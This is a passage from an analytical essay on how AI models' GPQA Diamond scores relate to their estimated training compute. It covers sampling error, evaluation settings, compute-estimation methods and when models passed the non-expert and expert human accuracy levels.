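A model's GPQA accuracy and its training compute are both estimates, and an error in either can move the point where the curve crosses a human accuracy. Anyone with access to the model can measure its accuracy again, but the company that trained it may never report how much compute it used.

### Prompts, worked examples and votes

Testers choose what text to put around each question. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, the question and the four options, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples before the question. Some testers also use majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and only its most frequent answer counts.

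These choices can change a score by several points. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) gives three Diamond scores for Claude 3 Opus, all with written working: 50.4% zero-shot, 53.3% with five worked examples, and 59.5% with five examples and a vote among 32 answers. The training compute is the same in all three cases. At the rate Denain found, about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the nine-point gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to nearly a sixfold increase. For the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* gives 59.4% zero-shot, which is below the original experts' 65%, and 67.2% with examples and voting, which is above it.

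A chart should use the same evaluation setting for every model. Epoch AI prompts models zero-shot and usually runs each one 16 times on the Diamond set. It tests only the chat versions of models, so its scores include the benefits of post-training.

Other testers follow their own conventions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running GPQA Diamond, each of which words the prompt differently. Their default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the wording may have had no effect. Prompts mattered more for older models, which are the ones near the non-expert line.

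Faulty access to a model can also lower its score. Testers often reach open models through companies that host them, and some of these companies return empty or shortened replies. The larger gpt-oss model needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to be tested properly on GPQA, but some companies allow fewer. Epoch AI normally removes such errors before it publishes a score, but a hurried tester may record them as wrong answers.

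### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test has only 198 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70% on the Diamond set, this gives

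√(0.70 × 0.30 / 198) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

For a score of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 6.4 points either way, or roughly 64% to 76%. That range contains three of the possible expert lines (65%, 70% and 74%), so a single run can't establish which of them the model's true accuracy exceeds. One standard error is equivalent to nearly a doubling of compute at Denain's rate.

Repeated runs reduce the part of this error that comes from luck in the model's answers, but not the part that comes from how well the 198 questions happen to suit the model. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. By his formula, 16 runs would cut the standard error by 39%, and an unlimited number would cut it by 42%. A tester who treated 16 runs as 3,168 independent answers would get a standard error of 0.8 points at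 a score of 70%, which is far too small.

Setting the temperature to zero makes runs more repeatable, but in Miller's true-or-false example it triples the part of the variance that repeating the runs can't remove.

In practice, luck affects scores considerably. Anthropic found that Claude 3's GPQA scores varied so much that it averaged ten runs, shuffling the answer options each time. Even with 32 votes per question, some runs scored in the low 60s and others in the mid-to-high 50s. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

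Comparisons are more precise when both scores come from the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 3.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.6 points when the models answer separate samples of questions. When they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.3 points. Comparisons with the experts OpenAI recruited gain some of this precision because those experts answered Diamond questions, while comparisons with the 34% and 65% lines gain less because those figures come from the extended set.

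### GPT-4 at 33% and at 39%

GPT-4's 39% was the best result in the original GPQA paper. Anthropic quotes a lower GPT-4 score from the same paper, 35.7% on the Diamond set, for zero-shot prompting (no worked examples) in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The 39% therefore probably came from prompts with worked examples, though this is unconfirmed. Epoch AI later tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 zero-shot on the Diamond set and got 33%.

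GPT-4's two scores, 39% and 33%, put it either five points above the non-expert line of 34% or one point below it. Chance could explain part of the gap between the scores. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 3.3 points for GPT-4's accuracy, so a single run at 39% would be 1.8 standard deviations above its average of 33%. The two zero-shot results, 35.7% and 33%, differ by less than one standard deviation.

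The right figure for a chart built from Epoch AI's runs is 33%, because the other models answered the same prompt. The 39% figure is a better guide to what GPT-4 could do with some help, but using it would require equally favourable prompts for every other model.

The name GPT-4 also causes confusion, because OpenAI sold several later models as versions of GPT-4. Epoch AI measured 43% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 41.4% for a version from January 2024. Pairing either score with the compute estimate for the original GPT-4 combines data from two different models.

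### Why some models score below chance

A program usually scores the test by searching each reply for the chosen letter. Epoch AI tells models to put their answer on the last line in a fixed format, and a reply without it gets no credit, even if the reasoning reaches the right option. A model can therefore score below chance if its replies often don't follow the format.

In Epoch AI's runs, Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 6%, lower than Mistral 7B's 14%. If both were only guessing, Yi-1.5-34B gave a readable answer to about 24% of the questions and Mistral 7B to about 56%. Meta's Llama 3-8B scored 30% with almost exactly the same training compute as Yi-1.5-34B, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of that 24-point gap is probably due to how well the two models followed the required answer format.

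Meta's tests support this explanation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a GPQA score of 28.8% for Mistral 7B, about twice its score in Epoch AI's test. For Llama 3.1-8B, Meta reports 32.8% and Epoch AI 25%. Meta's and Epoch AI's scores are much closer for larger models, at 51.1% and 51% for Llama 3.1-405B, and 33.3% and 33% for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

The disagreement is mostly among the weakest models, and for Llama 3.1-8B it equals most of the gap between chance and the non-expert line. Format failures lower the scores at the left end of the curve, so the rise to 34% looks steeper than the underlying growth in scientific ability. Giving each unreadable reply a quarter of a point, the expected value of a random guess, would remove much of this distortion.

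### Developers' own scores

Many charts combine independent results with scores published by developers. Developers have a reason to choose settings that raise their scores, so Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the developers' published scores for one leading model from each of eight companies. Scores are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
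|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its score comes from an outside tester whose results the company endorsed. The published scores are 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement of scores is rare.

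However, the comparison would miss modest overstatement. Epoch AI's standard errors for these models are 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the comparison to detect it. The sample includes only one model per company and leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65% for that model, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but can't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

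Published scores are usually good enough for a rough chart, but the discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet affects whether the model appears to match experts. Anthropic's score equals the original experts' accuracy, while Epoch AI's is ten points lower. At Denain's rate, closing that gap would take nearly seven times as much compute.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most reliable method counts operations. A model contains a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this backward pass costs twice as much: each layer needs one calculation for its parameters and another for its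 inputs. That makes two operations forwards and four backwards, so for N parameters and D tokens

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Few points on the chart have compute estimates as well supported as Llama 3.1-405B's. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

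Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token. It was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 236 billion parameters would make the estimate about eleven times too high.

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware. The estimator multiplies the total hours worked by all the chips by the top speed of each chip, which gives the most operations they could have done. The estimator then multiplies that figure by the utilisation rate, the share of top speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. Chips fall short of their top speed partly because they have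 to wait for data from memory or from other chips.

Both methods work for Llama 3-70B. Counting operations from its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's hardware estimate is about 1.6 times as high, at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It multiplies Meta's figure of 6.4 million chip-hours by a top speed of 990 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 43%. Epoch AI assumes slightly higher utilisation than Meta achieved with the 405B model because a smaller model is easier to spread across chips.

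The two results agree only if utilisation was about 28% or some of the chip-hours were used for other work. Epoch AI takes their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴. The results are 0.19 orders of magnitude apart, or about 2.3 points of accuracy at Denain's rate, which is less than the sampling error of a single run. For the older Llama 2-70B, the two methods differ by only 9%.

Estimators sometimes have only a training cost to work from. Press reports said that Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large. Epoch AI assumes a rate of €1.90 per chip-hour, which appeared in a social media post about the model, so €20 million would buy about 10.5 million chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, those chip-hours produce 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

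Almost every step of that calculation could be wrong. The company may have paid a different rate, "less than €20 million" is only an upper limit, and the company may have spent some of the money on experiments rather than the final run. If utilisation was 50%, the same money bought 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate matters more than most because Mistral Large scored 34%, the same as the non-expert accuracy.

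All three methods are meant to estimate the compute used in the main training run. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning separately, and reasoning models use additional compute for reinforcement learning.

### What GPT-4's interval does to a crossing point

Because OpenAI kept GPT-4's hardware and training time secret, Epoch AI had to estimate its training compute from secondhand reports. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The top of the interval is 5.4 times the bottom, or 0.73 orders of magnitude higher.

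Suppose a chart uses 39% as GPT-4's score and treats GPT-4 as the first model over the non-expert line. The lower crossing point then has the same compute interval as GPT-4. If models reached the expert line at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure invented for this example, the human range would be 0.68 orders of magnitude wide using the central estimate of GPT-4's compute, 1.09 using the bottom of the interval, and 0.36 using the top. Uncertainty about one model can change the width by a factor of three. This error doesn't cancel in the ratio of the two crossing points, because it affects only the lower one.

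An error in GPT-4's estimate affects a fitted curve less, because GPT-4 is only one of many points. But the largest models have the most influence on the upper end of the curve, and several of them have weak estimates. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Epoch AI had to use a speculative parameter count, and it allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 an even less certain rating, "Speculative", which allows for a factor of 31 either way. The rating reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and training data is least certain, so the narrower interval is the better guide to compute alone. If the factor of 31 applied to compute, GPT-4's could be anywhere from slightly below Llama 2-70B's to 17 times Llama 3.1-405B's.

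### The strongest models are missing

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Counting operations requires the first two, and the hardware method requires the third. Without them, models such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the top two on Vals AI's list in September 2026, have precise scores but no training-compute estimates to plot them against.

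According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the whole industry is opaque about training compute, not only these three companies, and Meta, which had documented Llama 3 in detail, published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Compute estimates were already missing for the best models in 2024. One of Epoch AI's early tables lists Diamond scores for 48 model versions, but only 20 have a compute estimate. The five highest-scoring versions have none: two OpenAI reasoning models, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best model with an estimate, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 51%, well below every expert line.

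When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knows. GPQA is one of the benchmarks it gives as an example. Points obtained this way would fall near the curve by construction, so Epoch AI says analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude them. Anyone who charts compute figures from a database needs to check how each one was obtained. Stanford HAI, for example, plots a compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models without a figure in Epoch AI's early GPQA table.

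Without those estimates, the chart consists mostly of open-weight models, plus a few older closed ones such as GPT-4. These are not a random sample of leading models. If better data or training methods give closed developers more accuracy for the same compute, their models reached the human accuracies with less compute than the curve suggests.

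## Which models passed each human level, and at what training compute

Models reached the non-experts' 34% accuracy in 2023 and passed the experts' 65% in September 2024. These dates are fairly reliable, because anyone with access to a model can test it again. The compute figures are much less reliable, because the first models to match the experts came from a company that doesn't publish the details needed to estimate their training compute. By some estimates, a model passed an expert level with less compute than GPT-4, which only just reached the non-expert level.

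### The record

The table lists the main crossings by date, using independent test results where they exist. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI, which used prompts without worked examples. Vals AI prompts models both with and without five worked examples, so its scores are not strictly comparable. The newest score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick come from calculations explained below. "Unknown" means there is no estimate, or only one inferred from the model's test scores.

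| Model | Date | Diamond score (%) | Source of score | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33 | Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35 | Epoch AI | Unknown | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43 | Epoch AI | Unknown | No |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 34 | Epoch AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 42 | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
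| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 35 | Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 51 | Epoch AI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70 | Epoch AI | Unknown | Yes |
| o1 | Announced September 2024, released December | 73.2 | Vals AI | Unknown | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 71.7 | Epoch AI | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ before reasoning training (unconfirmed) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 65.2 | Vals AI | Unknown | No |
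| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 74.2 | Vals AI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 67.4 | Vals AI | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Reasoning mode switched off |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71.4 (unconfirmed) | OpenAI | About 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 67.0 | Epoch AI | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1 | Vals AI | Unknown | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87.0 | Epoch AI | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
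| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3 | Artificial Analysis | Unknown | Yes |

### Twentyfold differences at the non-expert line

GPT-4, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B all score at about the non-expert level, with 33%, 34% and 35%. These differences are well within sampling error, since a score of 34% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. But GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as Gemma 2 27B, and Mistral Large about five times as much.

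DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, widens the spread in training compute to twentyfold. It scored 42%, more than two standard errors above the line, with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 should have scored about 16 points more than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points less.

Some models trained with more compute than DeepSeek-V2 scored below the non-expert line. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B scored 29% with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DBRX, from the American company Databricks, scored 30% with 2.6 × 10²⁴. Between about 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, you can't predict from training compute alone whether a model will score above or below that line. This twentyfold range equals nearly two years of growth if the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020.

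Errors in the compute estimates could explain part of the spread, but probably not most of it. DeepSeek-V2's figure is a straightforward calculation from 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens. GPT-4's figure is much less certain, and the spread would be 8-fold at one end of its 90% interval and 43-fold at the other.

DeepSeek-V2's 42% score may belong to DeepSeek-V2.5, a September 2024 model that merged two earlier ones. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V2 through an online service labelled "deepseek-chat", with no version number, and used the same label for V2.5. Epoch AI puts V2.5's training compute at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the score is V2.5's, the spread is about twelvefold. Without DeepSeek's models, the spread would still be tenfold because of Gemma 2 27B.

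Other tests also suggest that DeepSeek-V2 did unusually well for its compute. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the true figure. The average error across all the models tested was a factor of 2.2.

DBRX used over twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 but scored 12 points lower. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and DBRX came out only two months earlier, so neither that design nor the passage of time can explain the difference. The likely causes are the training data, other details of the network and post-training.

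The date of the crossing is easier to settle than its compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Epoch AI could not find a Diamond result for that version and used the June update instead. Claude 2, released a month after that update, scored 35%, which is too close to the threshold to count as a clear pass. The first clear pass in Epoch AI's data is GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, at 43%. GPQA came out that same month, so dating the crossing to GPT-4 or Claude 2 relies on tests run after those models were released.

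### The first models to match the experts

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. In the company's tests, o1-preview scored 73.3% and o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, its best earlier model. OpenAI said o1 was the first model to beat the experts the company had recruited.

Independent scores are a few points lower than OpenAI's. Epoch AI measured 70% for o1-preview, which is above the original experts' 65% and below the 74% level, but too close to the recruited experts' score to tell whether the model beat them. Vals AI measured 73.2% for the full o1. OpenAI ran o1 at the setting that lets it work longest on each question, which may explain some of the difference. On both OpenAI's and the independent scores, o1-preview passed the 65% level in September 2024.

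Accuracy varied widely by subject. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. In the original validation, experts answering questions in their own fields scored 57.9%, 68.9% and 72.6% in the same subjects. The experts answered the extended set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that o1 passed their average because it did far better than the physicists. It was about level with the biologists and probably still behind the chemists.

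The gains over GPT-4o were also uneven, at 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. One would expect this pattern if the physics questions depend more on reasoning than the biology questions do.

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, and Epoch AI gives no estimate for it, but a rough range follows from assumptions Epoch AI made in an analysis of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built its first reasoning models on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute, and that GPT-4o itself took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These assumptions put o1 between about 1 × 10²⁵ and 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵.

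The upper end of that range is about three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, including o3, which scored 84.1%. If that is right, the best models went from the non-expert line to well above every expert line while their training compute grew by less than half an order of magnitude.

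DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is a more extreme case. Its 71.7% is above the recruited experts' accuracy, and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, was cheap to train. The commonly cited specification of DeepSeek-V3 is 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is unconfirmed and leaves out the reasoning training that turned the base model into R1. Even if that training added 30%, the highest share Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's models, the total would be 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's central estimate and well below the bottom of its interval. DeepSeek-R1 used the least compute of the models in the table that reached the 70% line.

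### Models that answer without long reasoning

Reasoning models do much more computation on each question, an advantage that the training-compute axis doesn't show. The first models to reach the expert accuracy levels with ordinary, shorter reasoning are a fairer test of how much training compute improves accuracy.

Several models reached the original experts' accuracy in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, scored 65.2%, almost exactly the same as the experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% with its reasoning mode off, and xAI's Grok 3 scored 74.2%. Llama 4 Maverick followed in April with 67.0% in Epoch AI's test and 69.4% in Vals AI's. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make it an earlier case, but independent tests gave lower scores.

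These models differ by a factor of about 200 in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The central estimate is only 1.6 times GPT-4's training compute, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored twice as high.

Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-R1's base model. That count is misleading on its own because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, a larger Meta model with 288 billion active parameters, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times Maverick's total.

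All of these models also came out after o1, so their developers could use what the field had learned about training models to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example because the same model works with reasoning on or off. It scored 67.4% with reasoning off and 75.3% with it on, using nearly eight times as many tokens per question. Because the model had been trained to reason, the 67.4% doesn't show what pretraining alone would have achieved.

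### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3: crossing by larger pretraining

The chart is meant to show developers reaching expert accuracy mainly by training bigger models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are the closest examples, and both took far more compute to train than GPT-4.

Grok 3 has the better documented score and the better compute estimate. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times GPT-4's, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Epoch AI says Grok 3 was the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its score of 74.2% is above the 65% and 70% lines and level with the 74% line. The news article *Grok 3 Scales Up* described the release as a sign that using more training compute was still a workable way to build better models.

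However, the extra compute explains less than half of Grok 3's improvement over GPT-4. Grok 3 scored 41 points higher, but at Denain's rate, a 22-fold increase in compute would add only about 16. Llama 3.1-405B is a closer comparison because it came out only seven months before Grok 3. Grok 3 had 12 times as much compute and scored 23 points higher, while Denain's rate predicts a gain of 13. Better methods must have contributed to both improvements, unless the rate is steeper for models this large.

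Grok 3 also wrote more than other non-reasoning models. It used about 3,400 tokens per question in Vals AI's test, compared with about 1,900 for Llama 4 Maverick and 5,000 for o1, which is a reasoning model. xAI released reasoning versions in the same family, and some of their training may have affected the non-reasoning version.

GPT-4.5 is harder to place on either axis. OpenAI's score for it is usually given as 71.4%, but this is unconfirmed, and Vals AI's list does not include the model. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but appears to have inferred this from benchmark scores. If so, using the estimate to relate compute to GPQA accuracy would be circular.

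The hardware gives an independent estimate. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training run at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the two low values give

40,000 × 989 trillion × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the two high values give 5.6 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 would then have used between 6 and 27 times GPT-4's compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times, which falls inside this range, though it notes that no released numbers support them.

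Even the low end of the hardware-based range is nearly twice the compute that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 did about as well as Epoch AI's curves would predict for a model with half its compute or less. DeepSeek-V2, by contrast, used far less compute than its scores suggested.

GPT-4.5 is still the cleaner example of the two in one respect, because almost all its compute went into making a larger base model, judging by Epoch AI's illustrative costs of about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. But *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that its training data included material generated by smaller models. GPT-4.5 also had the benefit of any improvements OpenAI made to its data and methods in the two years after GPT-4.

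Grok 3 used about 14 times the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released the same month, and scored 7 points higher in the same tester's runs. At Denain's rate, it should have scored nearly 14 points higher. Larger pretraining was one way to reach the expert levels in early 2025, but other developers reached them without it.

### The distance between the lines

Pairing any model on the lower line with any model on an upper line gives a value for W, the width of the human range. The table shows how much W depends on which pair is used.

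| Model at the non-expert line or above | Model at an expert line | Ratio of compute | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | Grok 3 | 460 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Grok 3 | 220 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 22 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 6 to 27 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 (base model) | 3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (base model) | 0.16 | −0.8 |

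DeepSeek trained R1 almost two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, and in a different way, so the negative value in the last row mostly reflects how much less training compute good models needed by then. It doesn't mean that expert-level questions are easier than the non-experts' score suggests.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the most sensible pair for estimating the effect of larger pretraining, because both came from OpenAI and neither relies on long reasoning. Their W of about 0.8 to 1.4 is probably too low for a fixed method, because some of the improvement came from two years of other advances. Without those, OpenAI would have needed a larger increase in compute to get the same improvement. The W in the top row is likely too high, because it compares the most efficient model near the lower line with the model at the upper line that used the most training compute.

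Calendar time varies less. OpenAI released o1-preview 15 months after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 18 months after GPT-4's original release, and only 10 months after GPT-4 Turbo, the first model to clearly pass the non-expert line. Models without long reasoning took about 20 months from the June version of GPT-4, if we date Grok 3 to its presentation in February 2025 rather than to April, where Epoch AI lists it.

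Models took longer to pass the highest human level, the original experts' 81.2% on the Diamond set. The first to beat it was o3, whose release Epoch AI dates to 16 April 2025, 22 months after the June version of GPT-4. That is still shorter than the 3 years image-recognition programs took to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's.

The growth rate of the largest training runs may overstate how much compute increased over the 15 months, because the models that led on GPQA were often not the ones with the most compute. At fivefold a year, the largest runs would have grown about 7.5-fold in that time, giving a W of 0.9. If the leading models stayed below three times GPT-4's compute, as Epoch AI believes most of them did, that W is about twice the true value.

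### Scores near 96% and the end of the benchmark

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, has the highest score on Artificial Analysis's list, at 96.3%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is one point lower, or about two questions. At this level the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable. Their scores are also at or slightly above the likely ceiling set by flawed questions.

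The GPQA questions have been public since November 2023, so copies in the training data may have raised the scores of any later models. No one outside the companies that trained them can tell by how much.

Expert accuracy on the test is now common. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, 95 score at least 70% and only four score below 34%. One of those four, Laguna M.1, used almost 18,000 tokens per question and scored 27%, about the score expected from guessing. Such a low score probably results from answers that were in the wrong format or cut off, so it is weak evidence of how well the model knows science.

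The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 scored 87%, 13 points higher than Grok 3, and used only slightly more training compute. The models that later raised the record from 87% to 96% have no public compute estimates, so the chart has no points above Grok 4.

That is likely to remain the case, because testers are moving to other benchmarks. Vals AI has archived GPQA, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called it "clearly saturated" after "remarkable staying power". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test and excludes it from the company's main index. The science part of that index instead uses research-level physics problems and 70 research tasks that models do on a computer.

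## Reading the width of the human range off a fitted curve

Pairs of individual models give very different values of W, partly because the models in each pair also differ in developer, date and method. A curve fitted to many models averages out some of these differences. It also gives a crossing point for any accuracy, even one that no model on the chart has reached. Such extrapolation was far off on GPQA, where the best-known fit puts the expert crossing point at many times the compute of the models that soon reached expert accuracy.

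### Denain's fit and the models it left out

Denain's rate of 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, which holds above about 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from a fit to models released up to early 2025. Many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, are missing from the fit because Denain had no compute estimates for them. In an earlier version of the data, published by Epoch AI, 12 model versions scored 48% or more on the Diamond set, but only one of them, Llama 3.1-405B, had a compute estimate.

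Leaving out these models seems to make the line too low, judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained that model with 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the line gives 37% to 44%, but the June 2024 version scored 56%.

GPQA is still one of the better benchmarks for this kind of fit. Denain found a much noisier trend on a set of hard mathematics problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models' scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on two mathematics tests.

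### The widths the slope gives

On a straight line, W is the gap between two human accuracies divided by the rise per tenfold increase in compute. With the non-experts at 34% and the three usual expert figures, Denain's rate gives

(65 − 34) / 12 ≈ 2.6 orders of magnitude

(70 − 34) / 12 = 3.0 orders of magnitude

(74 − 34) / 12 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude

A model would therefore need about 400, 1,000 or 2,000 times as much training compute to get from the lower line to the upper one. If the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year and nothing else changed, that would take 3.7 to 4.8 years. In fact, o1-preview passed 65% only 15 months after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%.

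The rate is approximate. The first width would be 3.1 orders of magnitude at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and 2.1 at 15 points. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters at least as much as the choice of expert line.

The Diamond set's own non-expert figure, an unconfirmed 22%, can't be used to calculate a width because it is below chance and so doesn't match any level of compute. This rules out the 4.9 orders of magnitude obtained by subtracting 22 from the original experts' 81.2 and dividing by 12.

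### Using the fit as a forecast

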